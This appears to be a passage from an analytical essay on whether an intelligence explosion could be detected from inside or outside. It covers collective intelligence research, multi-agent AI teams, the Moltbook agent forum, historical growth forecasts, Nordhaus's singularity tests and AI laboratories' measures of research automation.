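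In 2017, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed data from several studies of collective intelligence and argued that the supposed general factor explained too little of groups' performance on many of the tasks. They also suggested that differences in effort could produce a similar pattern, since an unmotivated group would do badly on every task. The same year, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported three new studies with 312 people, in which individual intelligence accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups and taking turns made no difference.

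The largest analysis, by Christoph Riedl and colleagues in 2021, covered 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and again found a general factor. How the members worked together predicted it better than their individual skills did. Woolley co-wrote the paper, so it wasn't an independent check, but it used far more data than the critics had. Some groups are probably better than others at a wide range of tasks, but how much of this is due to cleverer members is still disputed.

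Even if Woolley is right, her factor doesn't settle Hutter's question. It compares groups with one another, and a group that beats every other group could still do worse than its best member working alone. The groups in the original studies also had at most five members, so we can learn little from them about groups of a thousand, let alone a billion.

### Voices inside one model

Evans and colleagues also see a kind of society inside individual AI models. Their evidence comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), a study that two of them worked on. The researchers gave 8,262 problems to DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and compared the transcripts with those of ordinary models developed from the same bases.

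Another AI searched the transcripts for signs of conversation. After adjusting for length, DeepSeek-R1's transcripts were 34.5 percentage points more likely than the ordinary model's to contain questions followed by answers. They also contained more changes of viewpoint. On one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1's transcript included repeated objections to its own steps, while the ordinary model's went straight to a wrong answer.

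The researchers then tested whether the conversational style helps. They took a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 and used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into 32,768 recurring patterns. One pattern was active, mostly in conversations, at expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". They strengthened this pattern while the model played Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target (such as 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4). Its accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent. Suppressing the pattern lowered accuracy to 23.8 per cent.

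This experiment shows that the pattern affects accuracy, but not that the model contains a society. Strengthening the pattern also made the model check its work and backtrack more often, which a person reasoning alone can do too. Other conversational patterns, chosen at random, improved accuracy by only about 4 percentage points more than random patterns unrelated to conversation. Most of the 28-point gain therefore seems to come from something more specific than conversation in general.

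A further experiment supports the social interpretation somewhat better. Kim, Lai and colleagues rewarded models only for correct, properly formatted answers, yet the models became more conversational. Models first trained on dialogues also improved faster than models first trained on monologues. Arguing with itself may therefore be a good way for a model to reason, but a single model with a single memory still produces every side of the argument.

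### When extra agents help

Agents working in a team have to summarise their work for one another and lose details each time, whereas a single agent can consult everything it has read and done. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured when teams outperform a single agent despite this loss. They tested nine language models from three companies on up to six kinds of task, for a total of 260 combinations of model, task and type of team.

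Each model worked either alone or in one of four types of team. In independent teams, the agents never communicated and a program simply joined their answers. Centralised teams had a coordinator that divided and checked the work. In decentralised teams, all the agents debated with each other, and hybrid teams had a coordinator but also some direct contact between members. The researchers gave single agents and teams the same tools and roughly the same computing budget. The table compares the average scores of some teams with that of a single agent.

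| Task | A more successful team | A less successful team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Computer administration | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

Teams did well at financial analysis because several agents could look into different sources at once. A single agent had to follow one lead after another and ran out of time to look widely. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team of three had one agent research the recipe and another check supplies that everyone could already see, so only the third agent did anything useful.

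Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could solve more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. If this holds generally, more capable agents benefit less from being grouped, at least until they move on to harder problems. But it is difficult to be sure with only six kinds of task, especially since financial analysis and web research, where single agents scored 35 and 32 per cent, are also easy to divide up.

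Kim, Gu and colleagues report that teams of AI agents amplified errors 17.2 times when the agents worked independently and 4.4 times when the team was centralised. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. The teams' task failure rate was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of single agents. The lower error amplification in centralised teams still suggests that it helps to have the work checked.

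The equal budgets made the comparison fair, but they limit what it can show about an intelligence explosion. When a team of four shares one agent's budget, each member can do only about a quarter as much, whereas in Hutter's scenario new members arrive with new computers. A team that does worse than a single agent on the same budget might do better on four times the budget, although it would also need to beat a single agent with that larger budget.

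*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) let the total budget grow as it added agents to teams that built web applications. The title refers to a 1975 book in which Fred Brooks argued that adding programmers to a late software project makes it later. Each agent had to process the least text in teams of about eight, and more in larger teams. One possible reason is that eight agents form 28 pairs that might need to communicate, while 16 form 120. This result covers only the amount of text processed, so larger teams might still have produced better applications.

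### Two million agents on Moltbook

People designed these teams and gave them their tasks. Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, has more than two million registered agents and no common task. The agents post, comment and vote in sub-forums, much as people do on Reddit. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes it as a society without human users. But people set up the agents and may tell them what to write, so it is hard to know how much of the behaviour is the agents' own.

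Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, tested whether a large number of agents would solve problems together without being told to. They define a group as collectively intelligent if it does better than its best member working alone. Using accounts that looked like ordinary agents, they posted 2,158 very difficult questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. 98.4 per cent of the posts received no comments from agents.

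Discussion showed no benefit even on the 35 questions that attracted comments. On four of them, at least one agent gave the correct answer, and on three the discussion as a whole reached it. Working alone, GPT-5.2 answered five of the 35 correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered seven. These differences are too small to mean much, but about three-quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant. The researchers then removed explicit answers from the comments and gave the rest to nine models as hints. Three models improved, one stayed the same and five got worse.

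Two easier tests help explain the failure. In one, Li and colleagues posted 103 school mathematics problems and spread the necessary facts over several comments. Agents ignored 93 of the problems, but 11 of the 12 attempts at the other 10 were correct. In the other test, an agent only had to continue a sequence of numbers. Agents ignored 35 of the 50 threads, and only 6 of the 17 comments on the other 15 continued the sequence correctly.

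The agents could therefore often combine information but rarely did. This is good evidence that a large number of capable agents doesn't automatically become a problem-solving group, but weaker evidence about what they could do if they had a reason to cooperate. Most people would also ignore a stranger's mathematics problem, and Li and colleagues didn't run the same test on a human forum. In other cases in 2026, large numbers of AI agents coordinated without anyone planning it.

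The number of comments per post on Moltbook may also have risen. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) covers the site's first eight months and reports over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents, or nearly five comments per post. Data from the first three months show only about 1.3 comments per post, though the two datasets may not be fully comparable. The longer study also found many of the statistical regularities seen in human communities. Groups of agents can evidently show these regularities even if they are unable to count together.

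*Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, August 2026) attributes the limits on collective intelligence to the agents' pattern of interaction rather than their abilities. In the early data, 93.5 per cent of posts had no replies. Where there was discussion, a few very active agents attracted comments from others who hardly interacted with each other.

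The researchers scored how equally active the members of each discussion were overall, with 1 meaning complete equality. Moltbook scored 0.41, compared with 0.69 for face-to-face contacts at a conference where 403 people wore sensors. Reddit, the fairer comparison, scored 0.52.

Lu and colleagues simulated how a convention spreads among 100 simple agents to test whether the pattern of contact matters. When 5 per cent of the agents began with the convention, about 91 per cent eventually adopted it if they met in pairs, but fewer than 2 per cent did if they met in threes. When 15 per cent began with it, 97 per cent adopted it even when they met in threes.

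The researchers emphasise this sudden jump, but they also found that groups needed more initial supporters than pairs did. Both findings follow largely from the simulation's rules. One contact could persuade an agent in a pair, but agents in groups waited for a majority.

In another experiment, agents based on 22 language models discussed whether to adopt a rule about stating how confident they were. With the same arrangement of discussions, adoption ranged from almost none to almost all of the agents, depending on the model, so the members' characteristics clearly mattered. Lu and colleagues stress that equality of participation hardly varied between models, but they had assigned the agents to groups themselves. They acknowledge that spreading a convention isn't the same as solving a problem, so their explanation for Moltbook's lack of collective intelligence remains a hypothesis.

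### What a member can see

Evans and colleagues give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy as a whole. They conclude that the system was functionally more intelligent than he was. They offer no evidence about what scribes understood, but a scribe would have seen mainly the tablets that he and his colleagues worked on. Historians have since read tens of thousands of such tablets and can work out how officials distributed barley across a province, which gives them a more complete view than perhaps anyone in Sumer had.

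Similarly, a Moltbook agent whose post gets no replies can't tell whether the post was dull or whether almost every post goes unanswered. Lu and colleagues could tell because they had the whole record. They also looked for accounts that seemed to be under common control, for example by searching for near-identical texts and for more than ten agents posting in the same thread within five seconds. They found at least one of these warning signs in 66 per cent of active agents. A participant reading one thread at a time would probably have noticed very little of this.

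Insiders may be worse placed than outsiders to notice a collective mind, because each member sees only a small part of it. An outside analyst with all the messages can look for patterns that no member could see. This differs from a speed explosion, where insiders can follow events at a normal pace while outsiders fall behind.

A member of a group could still learn a lot about the whole if somebody collected the information and the member could understand it. For example, the coordinator of a centralised team hears from everyone, and governments publish statistics about their own economies.

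Researchers cannot answer some questions even with a full message log. Lu and colleagues could not tell whether the suspicious accounts had damaged real discussions or had supplied most of the group interaction. Li and colleagues had to post their own problems because old messages could not show how agents would respond to problems they had never been given.

The log may also be too long to read. At ten seconds per message, reading the messages from Moltbook's first eight months would take one person more than seven years without a break.

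To apply the definition used by Li and colleagues, an analyst only has to give the same problems to the group and to its members separately, then compare the results. The analyst doesn't have to decide whether the group has a mind. If the problems call for mathematical proofs that a computer can verify, this would work even if the group were far more intelligent than the analyst. It would be much harder for a task such as managing an economy, where people disagree about which results are better and nobody can rerun the same year with the members working alone.

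## Records of long-run growth

Researchers can't rerun economic history, but records of population and output go back far enough for them to look for accelerations. The people who compile these records live within the economies whose growth they measure. If they can't detect an acceleration in their own data, Hutter's insiders might not be able to detect one either.

### A forecast with a date

In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published an article in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found that this formula fitted them well:

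*N* = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

Here *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. The date in the title is the day on which the denominator reaches zero and the population becomes infinite. Because the exponent is so close to 1, the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left, and each doubling takes about half of the remaining time. The population takes about a thousand years to double from the time of Christ and 34 years to double from 1960.

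Most animals breed more slowly as they become crowded. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that a larger human population might instead grow faster, because people can communicate and form coalitions against nature. Their model has the same form as the growth equation for self-improving AI, with *k* at about 2.

They gave the date a margin of error of five and a half years either way. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also ran the formula backwards, which placed the first human 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), some commentators took the whole paper as a joke about the population fears of the time.

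The date has now passed. The table compares the formula's mid-year values with the actual population. The later totals come from UN-based figures in Yeni Şafak's *Dünya nüfusu kaç kişi?* and, for 2026, from the US Census Bureau projection in Tulsa Today's *Today is World Population Day* (2026).

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5.0 billion |
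| 1998 | 6.5 billion | 6.0 billion |
| 2010 | 11 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2022 | 42 billion | 8.0 billion |
| 2026 | over 470 billion | 8.2 billion |

For three decades the real population exceeded the formula's prediction. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby pointed this out in *Science* in 1987, in "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The real population fell below the prediction in about 1993 or 1994, halfway to the formula's doomsday date, and the gap then grew quickly.

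The formula required the growth rate to keep rising, from 1.5 per cent a year in 1960 to 2 per cent in 1977, 3 per cent in 1994 and 10 per cent in 2017. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, quoted in UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), says the real rate peaked in the early 1960s. The real rate fell below the formula's in the mid-1970s, so anyone watching it could have seen the fit failing almost twenty years before it showed in the population totals.

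The forecast by von Foerster and his colleagues failed because people had fewer children. dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst* reports that the average fell from four per woman in the mid-1970s to about 2.2 now, and that the UN expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. Von Foerster and his colleagues had themselves recommended families of slightly more than two children. They thought this would be extraordinarily difficult to achieve, and mentioned heavy taxes on larger families as one measure people had already suggested.

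UA.News wrongly describes the 1960 model as exponential. An exponential forecast would have been very accurate, since three billion people increasing by a constant 1.5 per cent a year become about 8 billion by 2026. This is partly luck, because the real growth rate first rose and then fell. The 1960 model fitted the earlier data better, but its forecast for 2026 was wrong by a factor of more than fifty.

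The stated error of five and a half years was valid only if the formula itself was correct. *End of the world in 2026?* points out that a formula with a doomsday around 2100 and an exponent of 1.17 also fits the data reasonably well. That version still implies that the population is growing by 1.6 per cent a year today, but the actual rate is below 1 per cent.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson reads the same history as a series of steps between growth modes, with exponential growth within each mode. In figures Hutter quotes from him, the world economy doubled every 250,000 years while people lived by foraging, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution. A smooth hyperbola would give some warning because growth rates would rise gradually, but a new mode could arrive after a long period of constant growth rates.

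The move to farming made growth about 280 times faster, and the move to industry made it 60 times faster. Another jump of one of these sizes would cut the economy's doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. Hanson suggests a month or perhaps a week, but weekly doubling would require growth to become almost 800 times faster, a larger jump than either of the earlier ones. Hutter also mentions a milder possibility, in which computers dominate the economy and it doubles as often as computing speed does, every 18 months to two years.

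Two jumps are very little evidence for a third. The 15-year doubling time is also optimistic, because it implies growth of 4.7 per cent a year and the world economy has recently grown at about 3 per cent.

People living in the earlier growth modes could not have measured them. A farmer who lived for 60 years saw the economy grow by about 5 per cent in total, which one good harvest could hide. An economy that doubled every month would grow too fast for official statistics to track. Governments usually publish output figures every quarter, some weeks after the quarter ends. Output would rise eightfold between reports, and people would notice the building sites long before they saw the figures.

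### More people, more ideas

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism that would produce von Foerster's curve. Suppose each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, and everyone can copy an invention once it exists. A population twice as large then produces twice as many inventions. If each invention raises food production by a fixed percentage, and families use the extra food to raise more children, the larger population will grow twice as fast in percentage terms, which is hyperbolic growth with *k* = 2.

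Kremer tested whether more populous regions advanced further by comparing regions that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, Europe, Asia and Africa had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, in order of size. The inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, had died out. The test is clever because it hardly depends on ancient population totals, but it covers only five cases, which also differed in climate, crops and animals.

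In Kremer's 1993 model of long-run growth, more people produce more new ideas, which raise output, and the extra output supports more people. That last step eventually stopped holding, which the model allows for by assuming that richer families have fewer children. AI systems that do research could restore the feedback, because extra output can pay for more of them.

In 2020, David Roodman extended this kind of model by adding random shocks whose effects carry forward, so that it produces a range of possible histories instead of a single curve. He used estimates of gross world product (the total output of the world economy) going back to 10,000 BC. In the median history, output becomes infinite in 2047.

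Commenters on *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* raised two doubts about the date. First, Roodman treated the shocks as independent, whereas slow periods tend to be followed by more slow growth. Given about 40 years of relative stagnation, one commenter suggested a delay of at least 20 to 40 years. Second, population growth may have driven the past acceleration and won't do so again. Both seem to me good reasons to expect a later date, though the size of the delay is only a guess.

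Ben Garfinkel raised a more fundamental objection, also in 2020. He argued that most population figures for early history are close to guesswork, and that there is little sign of steady acceleration if the last few centuries are left out. The Industrial Revolution might then be a single jump, as in Hanson's account, rather than the late part of a hyperbola.

The US Census Bureau has collected estimates of world population that range from 170 to 400 million for the year 1, and from 254 to 345 million for the year 1000. These ranges are too wide to show whether the population grew or shrank over that millennium. Von Foerster's formula gives 95 million for the year 1, well below the lowest estimate, so it now looks wrong at both ends of the record. Many different curves can fit such uncertain figures, and a small change in the early ones can move the predicted date of the singularity a long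 way.

### Nordhaus's tests

Modern economic statistics are much better, and William Nordhaus used them in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017) to look directly for signs of an approaching singularity. He divides the economy's inputs into labour and information capital, such as computers and software. If firms can easily replace labour with information capital (an elasticity of substitution above 1), they spend a growing share of their budgets on it. Growth then accelerates, because information capital helps to produce more of itself.

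In Nordhaus's simulation, information capital improves by 10 per cent a year and the elasticity of substitution is 1.25. Growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. Wages also rise faster and faster, even though workers' share of total income shrinks towards zero. The growth rate rises exponentially, but output is finite on every date, so this is not a finite-time singularity. Nordhaus instead counts growth above 20 per cent a year as a singularity.

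He proposed six tests and applied them to the United States:

1. Is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1? Estimates are close to 1 and can't settle on which side, so he called the result ambiguous.
2. Is productivity growth rising? It isn't. Total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain, grew fastest in the 1950s and by only about 1 per cent a year from 2000 to 2014.
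3. Is capital taking a rising share of income? It is, by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000. In the simulation, growth passes 20 per cent a year when the share reaches about 80 per cent, which at this pace would happen around 2100.
4. Is the stock of capital growing ever faster relative to output? It isn't, since the ratio had drifted downwards since 1960.
5. Is information capital a rising share of all capital? It is, but it would take more than a century to reach 80 per cent.
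6. Do the statistics miss an acceleration that is already happening? If they did, productivity should be surging in the industries that use computers, and up to 2014 Nordhaus found no broad sign of that.

A separate test is whether consumers spend a growing share of their money on the goods whose prices fall fastest, which would raise overall growth. In data on 89 kinds of spending since 1929, consumers shifted their spending slightly away from those goods, which slowed growth by about 0.1 per cent a year.

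Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. In *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson describes four of the six predictions as rejected, but Nordhaus counted three as rejected and one as ambiguous.

The tests depend heavily on the model behind them. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes an economy in which machines produce data and the data make machines more productive. Output can become infinite in finite time even if capital and labour are not easy substitutes at first, so a singularity could follow even if the first test failed. The estimates that put a singularity a century or more away also assume that the shares keep rising at their past pace. Nordhaus expects an approaching singularity to "flash warning signals", which it would if it approached gradually. If growth changed only once AI systems could do nearly all research, these series might look normal until shortly before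 the singularity.

### The 2026 update

Economists at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab now repeat the exercise every month. Their *Tracking the economic singularity* keeps Nordhaus's second, third and fifth tests. It omits the first and sixth because the data are too poor, and the fourth because the ratio of capital to output might well fall during a growth explosion, as each machine produces more. That possibility makes Nordhaus's negative result on the fourth test hard to interpret. The economists added measures such as electricity generation and interest rates. Interest rates should rise if people expect to be much richer soon.

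For each of the 12 indicators, the economists fitted a model to data from before 2020 and worked out how much the indicator would vary by chance. A recent value in the top 20 per cent of that range counts as mild evidence, and one in the top 5 per cent counts as strong evidence. On 1 July 2026, two indicators gave strong evidence, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral, and the economists saw "no decisive evidence of transformation".

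Six of the 12 measures reached at least the mild level, compared with the two or three expected by chance, but several of them measure nearly the same thing. The two strong ones are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Both continue trends that began long before today's AI, and they count as strong because the method compares them with their 2010 level rather than with the trend. Growth in output and in productivity, which an explosion would eventually have to raise, was neutral. Interest rates had moved from neutral to mild since the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's previous edition.

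Participants can also disagree about whether growth accelerated in a year that has just ended, even when they are well informed and have some of the best economic statistics in the world. In February 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported the view of Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, that US productivity growth had doubled in 2025. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* put that growth at about 1.9 per cent, just under the long-run average. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* accepts that productivity has risen but attributes this to people working fewer hours, as in the 2009 recession, whereas rising output drove the 1990s boom. By July the lab's own tracker showed no break in labour productivity.

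### Milestones and memory

Writers on the singularity often use lists of milestones instead of statistics, such as the first stone tools, farming, writing, printing and the computer. The gaps between the milestones shrink towards the present. In 2006 the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber showed how easy it is to make such a list. He took a date around 2040 and looked one human lifetime of 80 years before it, then two lifetimes before it, then four, eight and so on. He found something important near each date, including farming about 10,000 years ago and the first civilisations about 5,000 years ago.

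He then suggested that the pattern might come more from memory than from history. People may give the same amount of memory to the last ten years as to the ten or twenty before that, and the same again to the forty before those. To someone who remembers the past this way, important events will always seem to crowd together just before the present, even if they happen at a constant rate. A monk in 1500 could have drawn the same graph and concluded that history was about to end. This would also help explain why people in many periods have thought the end was near.

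I find this a strong objection to milestone lists, including Kurzweil's, whose plots led Hutter to cite Schmidhuber's warning about data selection. It has much less force against measurements. A census doesn't give extra weight to people born recently, and world population did double faster in the twentieth century than ever before. Population figures are weakest for ancient times, where historians' guesses fall somewhere between milestone lists and measurements.

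### A singularity in the past

The statistician Cosma Shalizi argued in a 2010 blog post that the singularity has already happened. He identified it with the Industrial Revolution and the long nineteenth century, and thought it was over by the end of 1918. In that period, technology grew in ways nobody could forecast, daily life changed beyond recognition, and railways and telegraphs removed old limits of distance. The period also produced vast markets and bureaucracies, which process information without regard for the people in them.

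Shalizi has a good case if a technological singularity is defined as a change that breaks earlier models of the future. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that food supply would always hold population down, just as this was ceasing to be true. But nothing became infinite, and no mind became more intelligent than a human one. Shalizi's example therefore leaves open whether an intelligence explosion will happen, but it does show that people can live through a transition of this size and come to treat its results as normal.

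During the Industrial Revolution, people in Manchester could see the mills and knew that something had changed, but they did not detect the change in the economy's growth rate, which historians worked out later. Modern estimates put British growth per person in the late eighteenth century at well under 1 per cent a year. Britain held its first census in 1801, and governments began to publish national income figures only in the 1930s. The phrase "industrial revolution" became common in English in the 1880s, about a century after the event began.

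### Telling hyperbolic from exponential growth

Good statistics from the start would help participants detect the acceleration sooner, but noise would still delay them. Suppose an economy initially grows by 2 per cent a year and its growth rate rises in proportion to its size, so that output becomes infinite after 50 years, while booms and recessions move growth by about 2 percentage points in a typical year. An economist could check whether growth was faster in the second half of the data than in the first.

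| Years of data | Growth in first half | Growth in second half | Gap needed to stand out from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1% | 2.4% | 2.5 points |
| 20 | 2.2% | 2.9% | 1.8 points |
| 30 | 2.4% | 3.7% | 1.5 points |
| 40 | 2.6% | 5.5% | 1.3 points |

The gap becomes clear only a little after year 30, with less than 20 years left. Even then, it wouldn't prove that growth was hyperbolic, because a single shift to a faster growth mode would also make growth faster in the second half.

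A better test compares growth with the level already reached. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) proposes plotting the logarithm of the yearly increase against the logarithm of the level. The slope estimates *k* in the growth equation, so a value reliably above 1 points towards a singularity. The paper also searches for break points, so that a jump from one period of exponential growth to another isn't mistaken for hyperbolic growth, and it requires that physical limits are not about to constrain growth.

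This works only if the level has changed a lot, so the number of doublings in the data matters more than the number of data points. Monthly figures for one doubling are not much better than yearly ones. AI capability indices have the same problem because they go back only a few years. Errors in the level also distort the slope. If one year's figure is too high, growth will seem too fast just before it and too slow just after.

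Another check is to refit the curve every year and see whether the predicted date stays the same. If growth is truly hyperbolic, each new fit will give the same date with a smaller error, as von Foerster thought had been true of population since Charlemagne's time. If the acceleration comes from the way people remember the past, later graphs will give later dates. The date for world population has also moved, since anyone who keeps fitting a hyperbola after the 1990s has to put doomsday later each time.

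## Measurements and reports from AI laboratories

The companies that develop AI could notice an intelligence explosion long before it showed up in economic statistics. They know how much of their research their own models do, and they can test a model months before releasing it. In Hutter's terms, they are the closest thing today to insiders, while the public are outsiders who see only released products and what the companies choose to publish.

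The comparison is imperfect, because the staff of an AI company are ordinary humans who can hardly keep up with their own agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme example, in which OpenAI ran about 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents produced 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take one person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read, working full-time.

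People also read very little of the agents' daily work. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people review about 50 of them. The monitors flag only one or two transcripts per thousand, so people review at most about one in a million of all transcripts. Anthropic's engineers are therefore outsiders to most of what happens on the company's computers, though they are much better placed to observe it than the public.

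The public's view is also limited because today's companies mostly keep their records confidential, which a law or a contract could change. Hutter's outsiders instead lose track because the inside world becomes too fast to record.

### What the companies count

The figure Anthropic quotes most often is the share of its merged code (code accepted into the company's shared codebase) that Claude wrote. Anthropic put it at over 80 per cent in May 2026, up from low single digits at the start of 2025, and by November it was over 90 per cent. This measure is now so close to its maximum that it could hardly show any further acceleration. It also doesn't distinguish important code from routine code.

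In September 2026 Anthropic published a more informative measure, based on a scale that researchers at Epoch AI had proposed in June. The scale has six automation levels, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, "AI collaborates", agents do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, "AI leads", they complete most of a task from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve the work. Claude led under 1 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the work measured was fully autonomous.

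Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make these ratings. The word "leads" is also easy to misread. AL4 doesn't imply that companies are handing safety assessments and deployment decisions to agents, although Pistillo and colleagues write in their summary that the rise to 26 per cent means companies are increasingly doing so. Later in the report, they say that people still control those decisions.

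The 26 per cent figure also doesn't measure how much faster research is going. If the work that Claude leads took no time and everything else stayed the same, research would go only about 35 per cent faster. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, because people still have to check what it produces. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. An Anthropic study that Pistillo and colleagues quote found that Claude sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. Without the waiting, they would finish in a fifth of the time, so the company has a strong incentive to take people out of the process.

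OpenAI announced in September 2026, in *Research acceleration*, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI made the measurements itself, and people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security. By November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. Like lines of code, this ratio measures the amount of work agents do rather than what they discover. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

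### What outsiders can measure

Outsiders can test the models that companies release. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single scale. Not every model has been run on every benchmark, so Epoch AI uses the benchmarks that different models have in common to estimate the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together. This lets it compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026, even if the benchmarks that suit one are too easy or too hard for the other.

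According to Epoch AI, the best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI found that progress sped up by about 90 per cent in the spring of 2024. Since September 2024 the pace has been fairly steady, at around 14 points a year. An outsider with only this index would conclude that AI was improving quickly but the pace had hardly changed in two years. But as with chess ratings, a straight line on this scale could represent exponential growth.

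METR uses a unit that is easier to interpret. Its time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model can complete half the time. For software tasks, the newsletter Understanding AI gives these estimates:

| Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours |
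| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours |

The horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for that model at 50 per cent, but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. The horizon also differs from the time a model spends working. According to a passage quoted on Ftrain, apparently from Anthropic, only one turn in a thousand in the programming tool Claude Code lasts longer than about 42 minutes. In practice, people interrupt Claude, and it may need much less time than a person for the same task.

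In spring 2026, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, which was at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. Most of its tasks take people eight hours or less, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) shows that it was already working on better ways to measure capabilities as they advance. Longer tasks are slow to prepare, because timing a person on a month-long task takes a month, and the models improve in the meantime. Hutter expected outsiders' instruments to fall behind during an inward explosion, but METR's tasks have fallen behind even though progress has been much slower than that.

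Without a reliable recent measurement, forecasts depend on which past trend one extends. If the horizon was 16 hours in the spring of 2026 and doubles every seven months, as it did at first, it will reach about six working weeks by mid-2028. If it doubles every four months, it will reach about ten months of work by then, and if every three months, about four years of work.

Outsiders can also track AI companies' revenue. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, added up the revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. Growth in the total could speed up even if neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was growing faster than before, because OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic was becoming a larger share of the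 total.

The same thing happens with any two companies that grow at different constant rates. If one starts with revenue of 10 and triples every year, and the other starts with 1 and grows tenfold, the total goes from 11 to 40, 190 and 1,270. Its growth factor rises from 3.6 to 4.8 and then 6.7, although neither company's growth rate has changed. Todd therefore asks whether Anthropic can keep growing at its current rate once it makes up most of the market, which would be a real acceleration for the industry.

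### METR's investigation at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic said it had found no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI. METR was already checking this, with access from 12 August to 29 October to Anthropic's internal data, including the scores of unreleased models. It also interviewed about 15 staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

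The main published evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but considered this figure very uncertain.

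These results don't necessarily contradict Anthropic's earlier finding. If AI is responsible for 80 per cent of the increase from 1 to 1.9, then AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than double. The increase also came partly from models completed after the summer. But METR thought Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

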